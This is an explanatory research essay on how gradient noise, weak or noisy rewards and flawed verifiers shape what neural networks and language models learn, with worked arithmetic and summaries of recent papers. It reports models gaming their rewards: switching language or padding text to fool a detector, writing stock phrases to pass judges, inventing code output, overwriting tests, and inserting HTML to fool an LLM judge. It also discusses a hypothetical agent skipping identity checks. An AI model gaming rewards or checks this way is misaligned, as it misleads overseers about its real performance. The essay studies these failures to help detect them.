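Many researchers have attributed neural networks' ability to perform well on new data to this sort of noise. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network can perform well without it. They trained ResNet-18 to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, computing each gradient on all 50,000 training images. The network reached 95.68% accuracy on images it had not seen, comparable to the same network trained with a strong version of SGD. Both methods used randomly altered copies of the images, but the full-batch network still exceeded 95% when Geiping and colleagues removed that randomness too.

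Simply enlarging the minibatch did not achieve this. With default settings, full-batch training produced networks that neither fitted the training images well nor generalised well. Geiping and colleagues had to train for more steps, clip the gradients aggressively and add a penalty to the loss. They took the penalty from earlier theory, in which SGD behaves approximately as if it were minimising

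F(θ) + (γ/4) × (average of ‖∇F_B(θ)‖² over the minibatches B)

where F_B is the loss on one minibatch. The extra term favours parameters at which the gradients of individual minibatches are short.

The term also explains the drift in the two-parameter example. When uv = 1, the average squared gradient is (u² + v²) times the variance of ε, which is smallest when u and v are equal. To leading order, exact gradient descent on the loss plus this term shrinks u² − v² at the same rate as the noise does.

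This experiment is good evidence that a network can generalise well without gradient noise. It doesn't show that noise has no effect, since Geiping and colleagues had to reproduce part of its effect with the penalty. The result also comes from one type of network on one dataset, and two networks with the same accuracy may have learned different rules.

Other evidence is mixed. Geiping and colleagues cite work by You and colleagues, who could not tune full-batch training to match SGD, and several studies in which adding the right kind of noise improved training with large minibatches. *Stochastic Collapse*, published two years after Geiping and colleagues' paper, supports the view that noise changes which solution training finds. The two papers are compatible because a penalty could reproduce a useful effect of noise.

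The penalty makes variance act like bias. Each gradient estimate is unbiased, so no single step has gradient misspecification, but over thousands of steps the noise changes the model as if the developers had added a term to the objective. Comparing the average estimate with the true gradient at one point would not reveal this effect. The term is proportional to the learning rate, so it shrinks as the steps get smaller.

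None of these studies tested whether noise selects an aligned or a misaligned solution. They measured rewards in small decision problems, the variety of correct answers, the structure of networks and accuracy on new data. The theory gives no general reason to expect either result. For example, a preference for simpler networks might lead a help-desk model to learn one consistent rule for when to look up an order, or to learn the shortcut of looking one up whenever the customer quotes an order number.

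## Can noise too small to show in the loss still ruin behaviour?

Noise too small to show in the loss can still ruin behaviour if the model's actions shape the situations it meets next. Block, Foster and colleagues trained networks to control a simulated walking figure in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023). The reward could change by more than half its maximum within a few updates, while the loss barely changed.

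The networks learned by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's actions from recordings of the expert controlling the walker. The loss measures errors in single actions, but the reward depends on what happens when the network acts alone for 1,000 steps, with each action affecting the next situation. Block and colleagues call the effect "gradient variance amplification", because feedback between actions and situations magnifies the noise in the gradient.

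### Ruling out other causes

Block and colleagues made the task as easy as they could. The imitator learned from 900 recordings of 1,000 steps each, enough to prevent overfitting. The expert and the simulator were deterministic, so only the starting position varied, and they tested every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the same 20 starting positions. The expert was a small network that every default imitator could have reproduced exactly.

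Researchers tested the network after every update during one stretch of training. The reward varied by more than 50% of its maximum, while the loss varied by less than 1% of its range. They also took single checkpoints and moved the weights slightly along two sampled gradients. The loss changed almost linearly, but the reward jumped up and down between neighbouring points.

They then tried 278 changes to the training. The table gives the median, over three runs, of the gap between the highest and lowest reward during the middle half of training. The expert's reward is 1. One imitator is a plain four-layer network, and the other is a Transformer, the type of network used in language models.

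| Change to training | Plain network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited fresh recordings | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Six layers instead of four | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Two layers instead of four | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Three times the weight decay | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| A tenth of the weight decay | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Minibatches 16 times larger | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Averaged weights | 0.03 | 0.10 |

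The swings persisted even with unlimited data, so a shortage of recordings cannot explain them. Larger minibatches reduced the swings, and so did decaying the learning rate faster, which cut the Transformer's gap to 0.31 at the steepest setting. Averaging the weights over time worked best. All three remedies reduce the effect of gradient noise, so their success is good evidence that noise causes the swings.

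The results are slightly more encouraging than Block and colleagues' conclusion that architecture, scale and regularisation do not help. They acknowledge that shallower networks swung less. So did a Transformer with less weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls weights towards zero. Adding regularisation mostly made things worse or produced a network that was steadily bad. With half of its embedding inputs randomly switched off, the Transformer had a gap of only 0.05, but its average reward was 0.22.

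The size of the swings also depends on the task. Without averaging, the gap was only 0.03 for a simulated humanoid but 0.37 for a one-legged hopper. In the walker runs, the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, and both default imitators finished with the full reward. The risk from these swings is greater for a developer who stops early or keeps the learning rate constant. With 500 recordings and a constant rate, the plain network finished at 0.89 and the Transformer at 0.60. Averaging raised these to 0.98 and 0.97.

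### How a small error grows

Suppose a walker's tilt grows by 5% at each step unless the walker corrects it, and let k be the strength of the correction:

next tilt = (1.05 − k) × tilt

The expert uses k = 0.05, so a tilt of 0.001 radians stays at 0.001. Noise in the last few updates leaves one imitator with k = 0.03 and another with k = 0.07. On the expert's recordings, both differ from the expert's correction by 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002, so they have the same tiny loss. But the first imitator multiplies its tilt by 1.02 at every step, so after 300 steps the tilt has grown from 0.001 to about 0.38 radians, or 22 degrees. The second multiplies its tilt by 0.98, which reduces it to about 0.000002 radians over the same 300 steps.

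The two errors in k average to zero, but their effects do not cancel. The imitators' average tilt is 0.19 radians, compared with the expert's 0.001. If the expert had corrected more firmly, with k = 0.15, the same noise would have given factors of 0.92 and 0.88, and both imitators would have stayed upright.

Block and colleagues prove a general version for linear systems. If the imitator's error in each action is at most δ times the size of the state, the loss over H steps is at most of order Hδ², but the lost reward can grow exponentially with Hδ. Some errors, like the one that left k at 0.07, are the same size but do no harm. Block and colleagues therefore picture SGD as bouncing between low-loss models, only some of which amplify their errors.

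They also prove that the lost reward stays modest if the expert keeps errors from growing and the imitator is close enough to the expert. When the expert only just holds errors steady, as with k = 0.05, the imitator's error must be small compared with 1/H. For example, an error of 0.0001 in k would enlarge the tilt by only about 10% over 1,000 steps. Consistent with this, simulations showed no swings in a linear system that the expert held steady. Swings did appear in a second system, a spring with a "cliff" that ended the episode if the imitator crossed it.

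### Averaging the weights

The most effective remedy keeps a second copy of the weights and updates it after each training step:

new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × current weights

This is an exponential moving average, in which γ is a small number and older weights gradually lose influence. Training itself continues from the current weights, and developers use the average only to run the model. If 100 independent values of k scatter around 0.05 by 0.02, their average scatters by only 0.002. Even an unlucky average of 0.048 lets the tilt grow from 0.001 to just 0.0018 in 300 steps. (Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, so real averages need to cover more of them.)

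Averaging checkpoints removes the scatter between them but not a bias they all share. If a faulty gradient had pulled every checkpoint to k = 0.03, their average would also be 0.03, and the walker would still fall.

Averaging can also add bias, because the older weights make the average lag behind while a model is still improving. Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, correct for this by adding back a fraction of the distance between the current weights and the starting weights. For a quadratic loss with known curvature and simple noise, they prove that the ideal form of this correction removes the bias and that no other unbiased estimate has a smaller expected squared error. In practice they don't know the curvature, so they use a fraction that shrinks over time. When they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the corrected average did better than both the plain average and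 the unaveraged weights on reading, maths and school-subject questions, but too strong a correction made the reading score collapse.

Simple averages of checkpoints also seem to work for language models trained on long texts. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), weighted averages of checkpoints from the same run were more effective and stable than merging methods designed to resolve conflicts between models.

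### Do language models swing too?

A language model also predicts each new word partly from the words it has already written. Block and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter model on simple children's stories and compared what it wrote after consecutive updates. They gave each version the openings of 1,000 stories, cut at four different points, and had it always choose the most likely next token.

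| Stage of training | Completions that differed | With averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| About step 5,000 | 89.2% | 4.9% |
| About step 10,000 | 76.5% | 2.3% |
| About step 15,000 | 53.0% | 1.1% |

At step 15,035, a boy and his dog fought over a ball until the boy's mother intervened. One update later, they agreed to share it.

These results show that the text is sensitive to small changes in the weights, but not that any of it got worse. Block and colleagues call their study preliminary, and they did not score the stories' quality. Two completions differ if even one token changes. If each of 200 tokens had a 0.4% chance of changing, 55% of completions would differ, even if every version told an equally good story. The comparison also favours averaging, because the averaged weights change much less between updates than the current weights do.

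In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) scored the answers of seven models, with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, during training. Many individual answers kept flipping between right and wrong late in training, and larger models were not consistently more stable. Over the last fifth of the largest model's training, its multiple-choice score averaged 0.507 with a standard deviation of 0.029. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints reduced the variation on most tasks.

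*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on a science test varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models. Both effects are small compared with the walker's. The feedback explanation would predict this, because short answers leave errors little room to grow, but the models and tasks also differ in many other ways.

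### Agents with long tasks

Research on agents that work through long tasks offers less direct evidence. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reports success rates averaged over ten consecutive checkpoints to reduce the effect of fluctuations in single evaluations. This suggests the fluctuations were large enough to matter, but they could come from chance in the evaluations as well as from changes in the weights.

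Other studies vary task length and keep the model fixed. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), the success rate of GPT-5 variants on one set of simulated physical tasks fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 7% on the longest. The standard deviation over three runs was 6 points on both the shortest and longest tasks, and up to 23 points in between. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that average success across ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.0% on very long ones, and that the strongest models' results varied more on long tasks. Training noise cannot explain variation between runs of the same model, but these results show how much long tasks can magnify small differences.

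Such declines can occur even if one error does not lead to more. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, and any mistake makes the task fail, it completes H steps with probability r^H. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found this pattern in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) warns that this ordinary compounding can look like a special weakness in long tasks, and proposes measuring the gap between the actual result and the one expected from the separate stages. Amplification of the walker's kind should make the decline larger than the separate steps predict.

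Long tasks may also make training noisier. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), the variance of the final reward after a given action can grow exponentially with task length, which destabilises reinforcement learning. An agent trained on long tasks could therefore have both noisier weights and behaviour that is more sensitive to the noise.

### Is this underfitting?

The walker's training loss was close to its minimum, so "underfitting" sounds like the wrong word. The walker accurately predicts the expert's actions on its training distribution, which consists of situations the expert met, but it falls after its own errors lead it into other situations. It clearly fails when measured by reward over 1,000 steps, but the developers trained it on the imitation loss.

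An imitator that matched the expert exactly would earn the expert's full reward, so the loss has its minimum in the right place, and this is not a typical case of a badly chosen objective either. The noise term in the bound for SGD keeps the walker from reaching that minimum. The term is tiny when measured as loss but large when measured as reward, and the remedies that worked all shrink it. The footnote on variance in *A misalignment taxonomy* therefore describes the cause well. The post's proposed remedies fit less well, since larger networks did not reliably swing less, and the bound gives no reason to expect longer training at the same learning rate to help.

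The recordings also contribute to the swings. In a small informal test, Block and colleagues found that the swings seemed to shrink considerably when the expert also demonstrated how to recover from disturbances. Unlimited ordinary recordings had not helped, perhaps because the expert never stumbled in them and so never showed how to recover.

### Checks that score single responses

None of these studies measured unsafe behaviour, so the lesson for safety testing is an inference. A check that scores single responses has much the same weakness as the imitation loss. Suppose the help-desk model becomes an agent whose jobs take 200 steps. One checkpoint handles each step safely 99.5% of the time, and the next 99.0% of the time. In a test of 1,000 single steps, the first would fail about 5 times and the second about 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the steps are independent,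 the first would complete 37% of its jobs without an unsafe step, and the second 13%.

The gap could widen if one lapse makes the next more likely. For example, an agent that has skipped an identity check might read its own earlier message and treat the customer as verified. An agent that notices and repairs its lapses would be more like the walker with a factor of 0.98, so a test of single responses might make it look less safe than it is.

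*T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to use the command line, recommends evaluating performance on long tasks separately instead of inferring it from a standard benchmark. The same seems sensible for safety. Developers would need to run whole tasks from several starting points, using the exact weights they plan to release. If they average the weights after testing, they should test the resulting model too.

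## What do weak or noisy rewards leave unlearned?

Weak or noisy rewards tend to leave unlearned whatever the model seldom does. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so it can reinforce a rare response only if the model samples it and the reward distinguishes it from the others.

Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time. In about 92% of groups of eight attempts, every attempt earns 0, so every advantage is 0 and GRPO gets no gradient from the group. The same happens when a model nearly always succeeds, because most groups then contain only successes.

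Empty groups do not bias the update, since the few groups with a success still push the right way on average, but they leave the average push very small. If one parameter θ sets the success rate p, as in the help-desk example, a group moves θ in proportion to the standard deviation of its rewards. In groups of eight this averages 0.46 when p is 50% and 0.026 when p is 1%, so learning starts about 18 times more slowly. If p is exactly zero, it never starts, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, point out. (A real model might still pick up the skill from other problems, because they share its parameters.)

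Groups of 64 would contain a success 47% of the time, but would take eight times as much computation. *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) spends extra computation only on problems where the first few attempts all fail. It makes about 20 more attempts at these with more random sampling, keeps only the successes from this second round, and reuses them in later updates. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 55.1% on four tests of reasoning about images, a small gain over the 54.2% with GRPO. The method also adds some bias, because discarding failures and sampling more randomly both move the average update away from the policy gradient.

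### When the exact gradient is nearly zero

Better sampling cannot help if the exact gradient is itself tiny. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for any one prompt

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6Lγ · s^(2/3)

Here V is the expected reward, L is the output length, γ measures how strongly the parameters affect the model's scores for each token, and s is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's possible answers. If nearly all of the model's likely answers earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if that reward is low. Razin and colleagues cite attempts to reverse a model's existing behaviour as a typical case.

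In the one-parameter example, with a reward of 1 for success, the exact gradient is p(1 − p). At a learning rate of 0.1, raising p to 50% takes about 1,080 steps from 1% and about 10,100 steps from 0.1%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate a correct answer, has a gradient of 1 − p and takes about 56 and 79 steps from the same starting points.

Razin and colleagues found many such prompts in three of seven text datasets. On one of the three, a set of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average reward of 0.101, while supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.537. Part of that difference comes directly from the fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning also added roughly 5 to 18 times as much reward after fine-tuning as it did alone. Raising the learning rate or making the sampling more random did not help.

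Poor sampling does not explain the failure in small classifiers with so few possible answers that the exact gradient could be computed. Even with that gradient, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on inputs where the model's likely answers all earned the same low reward. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, though the language models tested, GPT-2 and T5-base, were small.

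A reward model can cause the same problem by scoring answers too similarly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model's scores vary little over the answers the trained model gives, both the score and the true reward rise slowly. A reward model that gives every correct answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50 ranks them perfectly, but the gradient is 100 times weaker than with scores of 1 and 0. GRPO would undo this by dividing by the standard deviation, but that would also magnify any errors in the scores. The variation also depends on which answers the trained model gives, so the same reward model can improve one model quickly and another slowly.

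### Checkers that make random mistakes

A verifier that decides whether answers are correct can reject correct ones and accept wrong ones. Suppose it accepts correct answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. Correct answers then get an average reward of t and wrong ones get f, so the average policy gradient is t − f times what it would be with a perfect verifier. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, learning proceeds at 70% of full speed. Learning stops when t equals f, and training favours wrong answers when f is larger.

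Rad and colleagues derive the same dependence on the sign of t − f for GRPO. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs. They ran hidden tests on each program and flipped some of the results at random. Each figure in the table averages five runs of 1,410 steps with groups of eight. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

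| Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | t − f | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results support the prediction about direction well, although part of the collapse in the last row may come from answers so long that the software cut them off and scored them zero. They support the paper's slogan, "rate, not fate", less well. The slogan means that noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, which would happen whether noise slowed learning or lowered the level the model could eventually reach. Rad and colleagues remain agnostic about the end point.

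Their theory also gives an exception. With a KL penalty, training settles where the reward balances the penalty, so noise that weakens the reward lowers the final success rate. Suppose a reference model solves a problem 1% of the time and the penalty strength β is 0.2. The best policy under a perfect checker succeeds 60% of the time. Under a noisy checker with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the best policy succeeds only 25% of the time, and longer training would not raise this.

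*Checking the Checkers* surveys other experiments with random errors, and their results differ widely. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although t − f was still 0.4. In another study, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. That study used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, so large drops are less surprising. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen models, so it is hard to know how typical their tolerance of errors is.

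### Is it worse to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones?

In the two settings of the Python experiment with t − f = 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones, by 1.4 points. Rad and colleagues say this supports their formula for late training, but the formula predicts the opposite, that a model that is already nearly always right improves faster if the checker never rejects correct answers.

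The formula probably doesn't apply here, because the model was still failing most problems. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and the checker has t − f = 0.7, GRPO with groups of eight keeps about 70% of its average push on θ when all the checker's errors are rejections of correct answers. It keeps only 52% when all the errors are acceptances of wrong answers, because only about 3% of the accepted answers are then correct. The 70% and 52% swap when the model succeeds 99% of the time. A strict checker therefore works better on problems the model rarely solves, and a lenient one works better on problems it almost always solves.

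Real checkers differ in the errors they make. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a rule-based checker on MATH-500 rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Developers who know a checker's error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a reward that is correct on average. The standard formula for such a reward is (reward − f)/(t − f), where t is the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer and f is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, an accepted answer counts as 1.14 and a rejected one as −0.29. If the error rates are the same for every answer, the correction only adds a baseline and raises the learning rate. It helps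 more when the rates differ between answers, for example because the checker rejects correct answers in an unusual format. As t approaches f, the corrected rewards become very large, which increases gradient variance.

A second correction by Cai and colleagues needs only the rate of wrong rejections, and they found it more stable under heavy noise. *Checking the Checkers* reports that this correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when errors depended on the answer's format, but raised scores by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

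### When one kind of wrong answer gets through

A checker's average error rate can hide a more serious problem, a bias towards one kind of wrong answer. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of correct answers, 95% of confident wrong guesses and 20% of other wrong answers. If confident guesses make up 2% of wrong answers, the overall rate of accepting wrong answers, f, is 0.215 and the checker looks fine. Yet a model gets the most reward by always guessing confidently. Longer training makes this error worse, though it may take a long time to show. If the model otherwise answers correctly, the advantage of guessing is only 0.05, and exact updates to a single parameter would need about 21,600 steps to raise guessing from 1% to 50%.

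In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how predictable checker errors affect learning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals for 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 problems per step. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors and predictable rejections mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by adding repetitive English words.

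Checkers did lasting damage when the wrong answers they accepted were predictable. In *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy stopped at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it accepted any answer containing "python". Models that wrote "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, but models that wrote "python" produced code they could not run and made up its output. A checker's initial error rate did not predict how much harm it did. One that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm.

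Egashira and colleagues controlled the errors exactly and measured true accuracy throughout, so their results are strong evidence against treating all errors as random noise. The errors were artificial and the task was simple arithmetic, but similar failures have occurred with real checkers. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model that learned to answer almost every question with "Thought Process:", because the language model judging it accepted that phrase.

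Using a perfect checker on every tenth step turned the plateaus into mere delays. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step.

### Rewards for partial progress

When full success is rare, developers often add smaller rewards for useful steps. This is called reward shaping, and it gives GRPO differences in reward to learn from. The smaller rewards can also dominate training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which scales up small differences when no attempt fully succeeds.

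Suppose a model earns 1 point for fixing a bug and 0.05 for running the tests. If nobody in a group of eight fixes the bug and four attempts run the tests, GRPO gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. It would give the same advantages if half the attempts had fixed the bug and the rest had earned nothing. If one attempt does fix it, three others run the tests and four do neither, the advantages are 2.64, −0.29 and −0.44. The advantage for running the tests without fixing the bug is then only 0.15 higher than for doing nothing, instead of 2. But if the model fixes the bug in 1% of attempts, fewer than a tenth of the groups include a fix, so the small bonus controls most of its training.

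The same happens when every attempt succeeds. For example, a small bonus for short answers then determines the whole update. Without division by the standard deviation, the bonus would keep its intended size.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a software-repair project that may fit this pattern. Training on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs, first collapsed and later became "stable but not learning". In his troubleshooting guide, Verma links this run to a reward above zero and a flat solve rate. Rewarding activity instead of repair would produce those symptoms, but so would a task beyond the model's ability, which Verma advises checking first. A single project on a small budget cannot settle which explanation is right.

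After a search agent exploited a reward with several parts, Verma changed the reward to give bonuses only for correct answers. The agent can then no longer earn bonuses for activity that doesn't lead to a correct answer, but when every attempt in a group fails, the group again provides no learning signal.

### Lucky successes

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so a lone success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.87. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) object in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question gets the same weight as sound reasoning, and argue that this teaches models to guess.

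A large weight on a rare success does not by itself make GRPO favour guessing. In a group with one success and 15 failures, each failure gets a weight of −0.26, so together the failures balance the success, and most guesses are among the failures. On average, GRPO favours guessing only if it succeeds more often than the model's other approaches to that question. With four options, guessing works 25% of the time. If the model's reasoning works 5% of the time, an exact gradient would also favour guessing, and the fault lies in the reward, which depends only on the final answer. When guessing does not succeed more often than the other approaches, the large weight mainly adds variance.

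Their remedy gives every success the same weight and scales the failures to balance it. Within a group, the ratio of the two weights is the same as in GRPO, so the remedy changes how much each group counts but not the direction of its update. It reduces the weight of a lone success whether the model guessed or reasoned. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 36.6% on eight maths tests, against 34.2% with GRPO and 36.3% with DAPO, another GRPO variant. Some of the tests seem very short, since the rise from 65.62% to 71.88% on one of them matches two more correct answers out of 32. These results suggest that the weights matter, but not that the model guesses less.

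A model can also be rewarded by luck when the checker accepts a wrong answer. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about half the accepted answers are wrong. Reusing rare successes, as EFRame does, would then repeatedly train the model on those wrong answers too.

### Rare misconduct

Training has few chances to correct misconduct that a model rarely commits. Suppose the help-desk model skips the identity check in a fraction p of address changes and loses 1 point each time. The exact gradient again has size p(1 − p). At a learning rate of 0.1, reducing p from 10% to 1% takes about 950 steps, and reducing it from 1% to 0.1% takes about 9,050. Each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long as the one before. At 0.1%, the model would still skip the check about 1,000 times in a million address changes. Correction is even slower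 if customers rarely ask for address changes in training, as in the earlier example of a rare habit.

Supervised fine-tuning on good responses works well for rare skills, but it would not speed this up much. The model already gives good responses nearly every time, so imitating them barely changes it. Reducing the rate of bad responses from 1% to 0.1% would again take about 9,000 steps.

Misconduct that earns a reward becomes common much faster. If skipping the check gained a point instead of losing one, p would rise from 1% to 50% in about 1,080 steps, because the more often the model skips the check, the more examples training has to reinforce.

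*Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which six models first learned from worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. The models were then trained with reinforcement learning, using tests they could overwrite. Two began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

Egashira and colleagues also found that, when they rewarded particular three-word phrases, the rarer ones faded if they tended to accompany wrong answers but became more common if they tended to accompany correct ones. By analogy, rare misconduct may be most likely to spread when it occurs alongside good work. The analogy is loose because the phrases were harmless and appeared in at least 5% of the model's answers before training.

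Neither experiment measured how slowly a penalty removes rare misconduct, so only the arithmetic supports that part of the argument. If that arithmetic holds for real models, developers would do better to find situations where the misconduct is common and train on those. A model that skips the check 20% of the time when a customer claims to be in a hurry would skip it at least once in 83% of groups of eight. At a rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups would contain a case to penalise.

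## How could a developer tell the two errors apart?

Suppose the finished help-desk model skips the identity check in 5% of address changes. A developer can't tell from that figure alone whether the gradient was biased, the model had not finished learning or the reward was wrong. Retraining the model gives the developer a better chance of finding out, because the explanations predict different responses to changes in training. *A misalignment taxonomy* recommends larger models and longer training for underfitting, which implies two tests, and the error bound for SGD suggests more. The table shows what each explanation predicts would happen to the 5% rate.

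| Change to training | Biased gradient | Noisy gradient | Short training or small model | Flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train longer | Stays or grows | Keeps fluctuating | Shrinks if training was too short | Stays or grows |
| Smaller steps, and more of them | Stays | Shrinks | Stays | Stays |
| Larger batches | Stays | Shrinks | Stays | Stays |
| Larger model | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Shrinks if the model was too small | Stays or grows |
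| New random seeds | Similar in every run | Differs between runs | Similar in every run | Similar in every run |
| New estimator, same reward | Changes | Shrinks if the new estimator is less noisy | Shrinks if the new estimator learns faster | Stays |

Only changing the estimator separates a biased gradient from a flawed reward.

A developer can also look for bias without retraining by averaging many gradient estimates at fixed parameters and comparing the result with the average from an unbiased estimator. In the example of mismatched software, the biased average is −0.4 and the true gradient is +0.5. With 1,000 replies, each average would have a standard error of about 0.14, so the difference would be obvious. The developer should make this comparison separately for the behaviour being investigated, since the averages can agree overall even when the gradient for a rare behaviour is wrong.

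### How the tests can mislead

Longer training and larger models also make it easier to exploit flaws in a reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems. Another language model, which could see the correct answers, scored the responses. The smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, learned to fool this judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. Its true accuracy peaked early and ended at 20.7%, up from 3.0% before training, while the judge's scores kept rising. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 37.5% to 1.9% accuracy. A developer who mistook the smaller model's poor result for underfitting and switched to the larger one would have ended up with a much less accurate model.

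A decline in accuracy during long training doesn't prove that the reward is flawed. In another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, a fixed rule checked answers to harder maths questions. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points on the easiest of five groups of questions and fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points on the other four. The researchers interpret this as a form of reward hacking in which the model concentrates on easy questions. But the second-easiest group lost the most, so overfitting or unstable training seems just as plausible.

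The step size can matter even when the gradient has no noise. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny Transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. They could calculate the gradient exactly because there were only 100 possible answers. In one version, the checker accepted the same wrong answer to every problem. Before training, about 13% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong. Training with a learning rate of 0.001 raised this share by about 3 percentage points on average, while a rate of 0.003 raised it by 60.

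A developer who saw the misbehaviour shrink at a lower learning rate might blame gradient noise, even though the cause was a flaw in the checker. Every run lasted 400 steps, so the models trained at the lower rate may also have had too little time to drift as far towards the wrong answer, although they already earned nearly the maximum reward. Running them for longer would show how much of the difference was due to time.

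The same experiment shows that differences between seeds do not always come from gradient noise. At the lower learning rate, the share of accepted answers that were wrong ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs, even though the gradient had no sampling noise. The starting models differed between seeds, and reinforcement learning magnified the differences. To isolate gradient noise, a developer should start every run from the same model and vary only the sampling. The developer also needs enough runs, because if a fault appears in 20% of runs, a set of five will miss it about a third of the time.

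A developer can enlarge a GRPO batch by sampling more responses to each question, but this also changes how GRPO weights the questions. Adding more questions instead is a cleaner way to tell the two errors apart.

A developer could instead keep the estimator and repair the reward, but a partial repair can mislead them about the cause. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrong answers from the checker's accepted list. The first removed a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem, and the second removed wrong answers that differed between problems. At the lower learning rate, accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At the higher rate, the gap grew to 38 points. A developer who chose the less effective repair might see the fault persist and wrongly conclude that the reward was not the cause.

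### Same reward, different optimiser

Even changing the estimator is a weaker test than the table suggests, because the optimiser can affect how far a model exploits a flawed reward. Li and colleagues used their checker with Adam (a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter), plain SGD, and GRPO with groups of eight. When the checker accepted a given wrong answer on only one problem, all three methods reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, that share rose slightly on average under Adam, by 66 percentage points under GRPO, and to 100% under SGD.

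This happens because the problems share parameters. When the checker accepts the wrong answer on one problem, the model becomes more likely to give that answer on others, and a rejection makes it less likely. Li and colleagues tested this by giving every problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems on which the checker accepted the same wrong answer then no longer affected the outcome, and accuracy reached 95.9% even when the checker accepted it on all of them. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but only in a toy model that had learned the wrong answers from contaminated training data.

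Ackermann and colleagues changed the reward and the update separately, which makes their results easier to interpret. Besides ordinary training and training with a KL penalty, they tried gradient regularisation, which maximises

J − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training away from places where a small change in the parameters would change the reward sharply. To estimate its effect, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. The table gives accuracy on the school maths problems in per cent.

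| Training | 0.5B model, fixed rule | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, fixed rule | 1.5B model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 20.7 | 72.9 | 1.9 |
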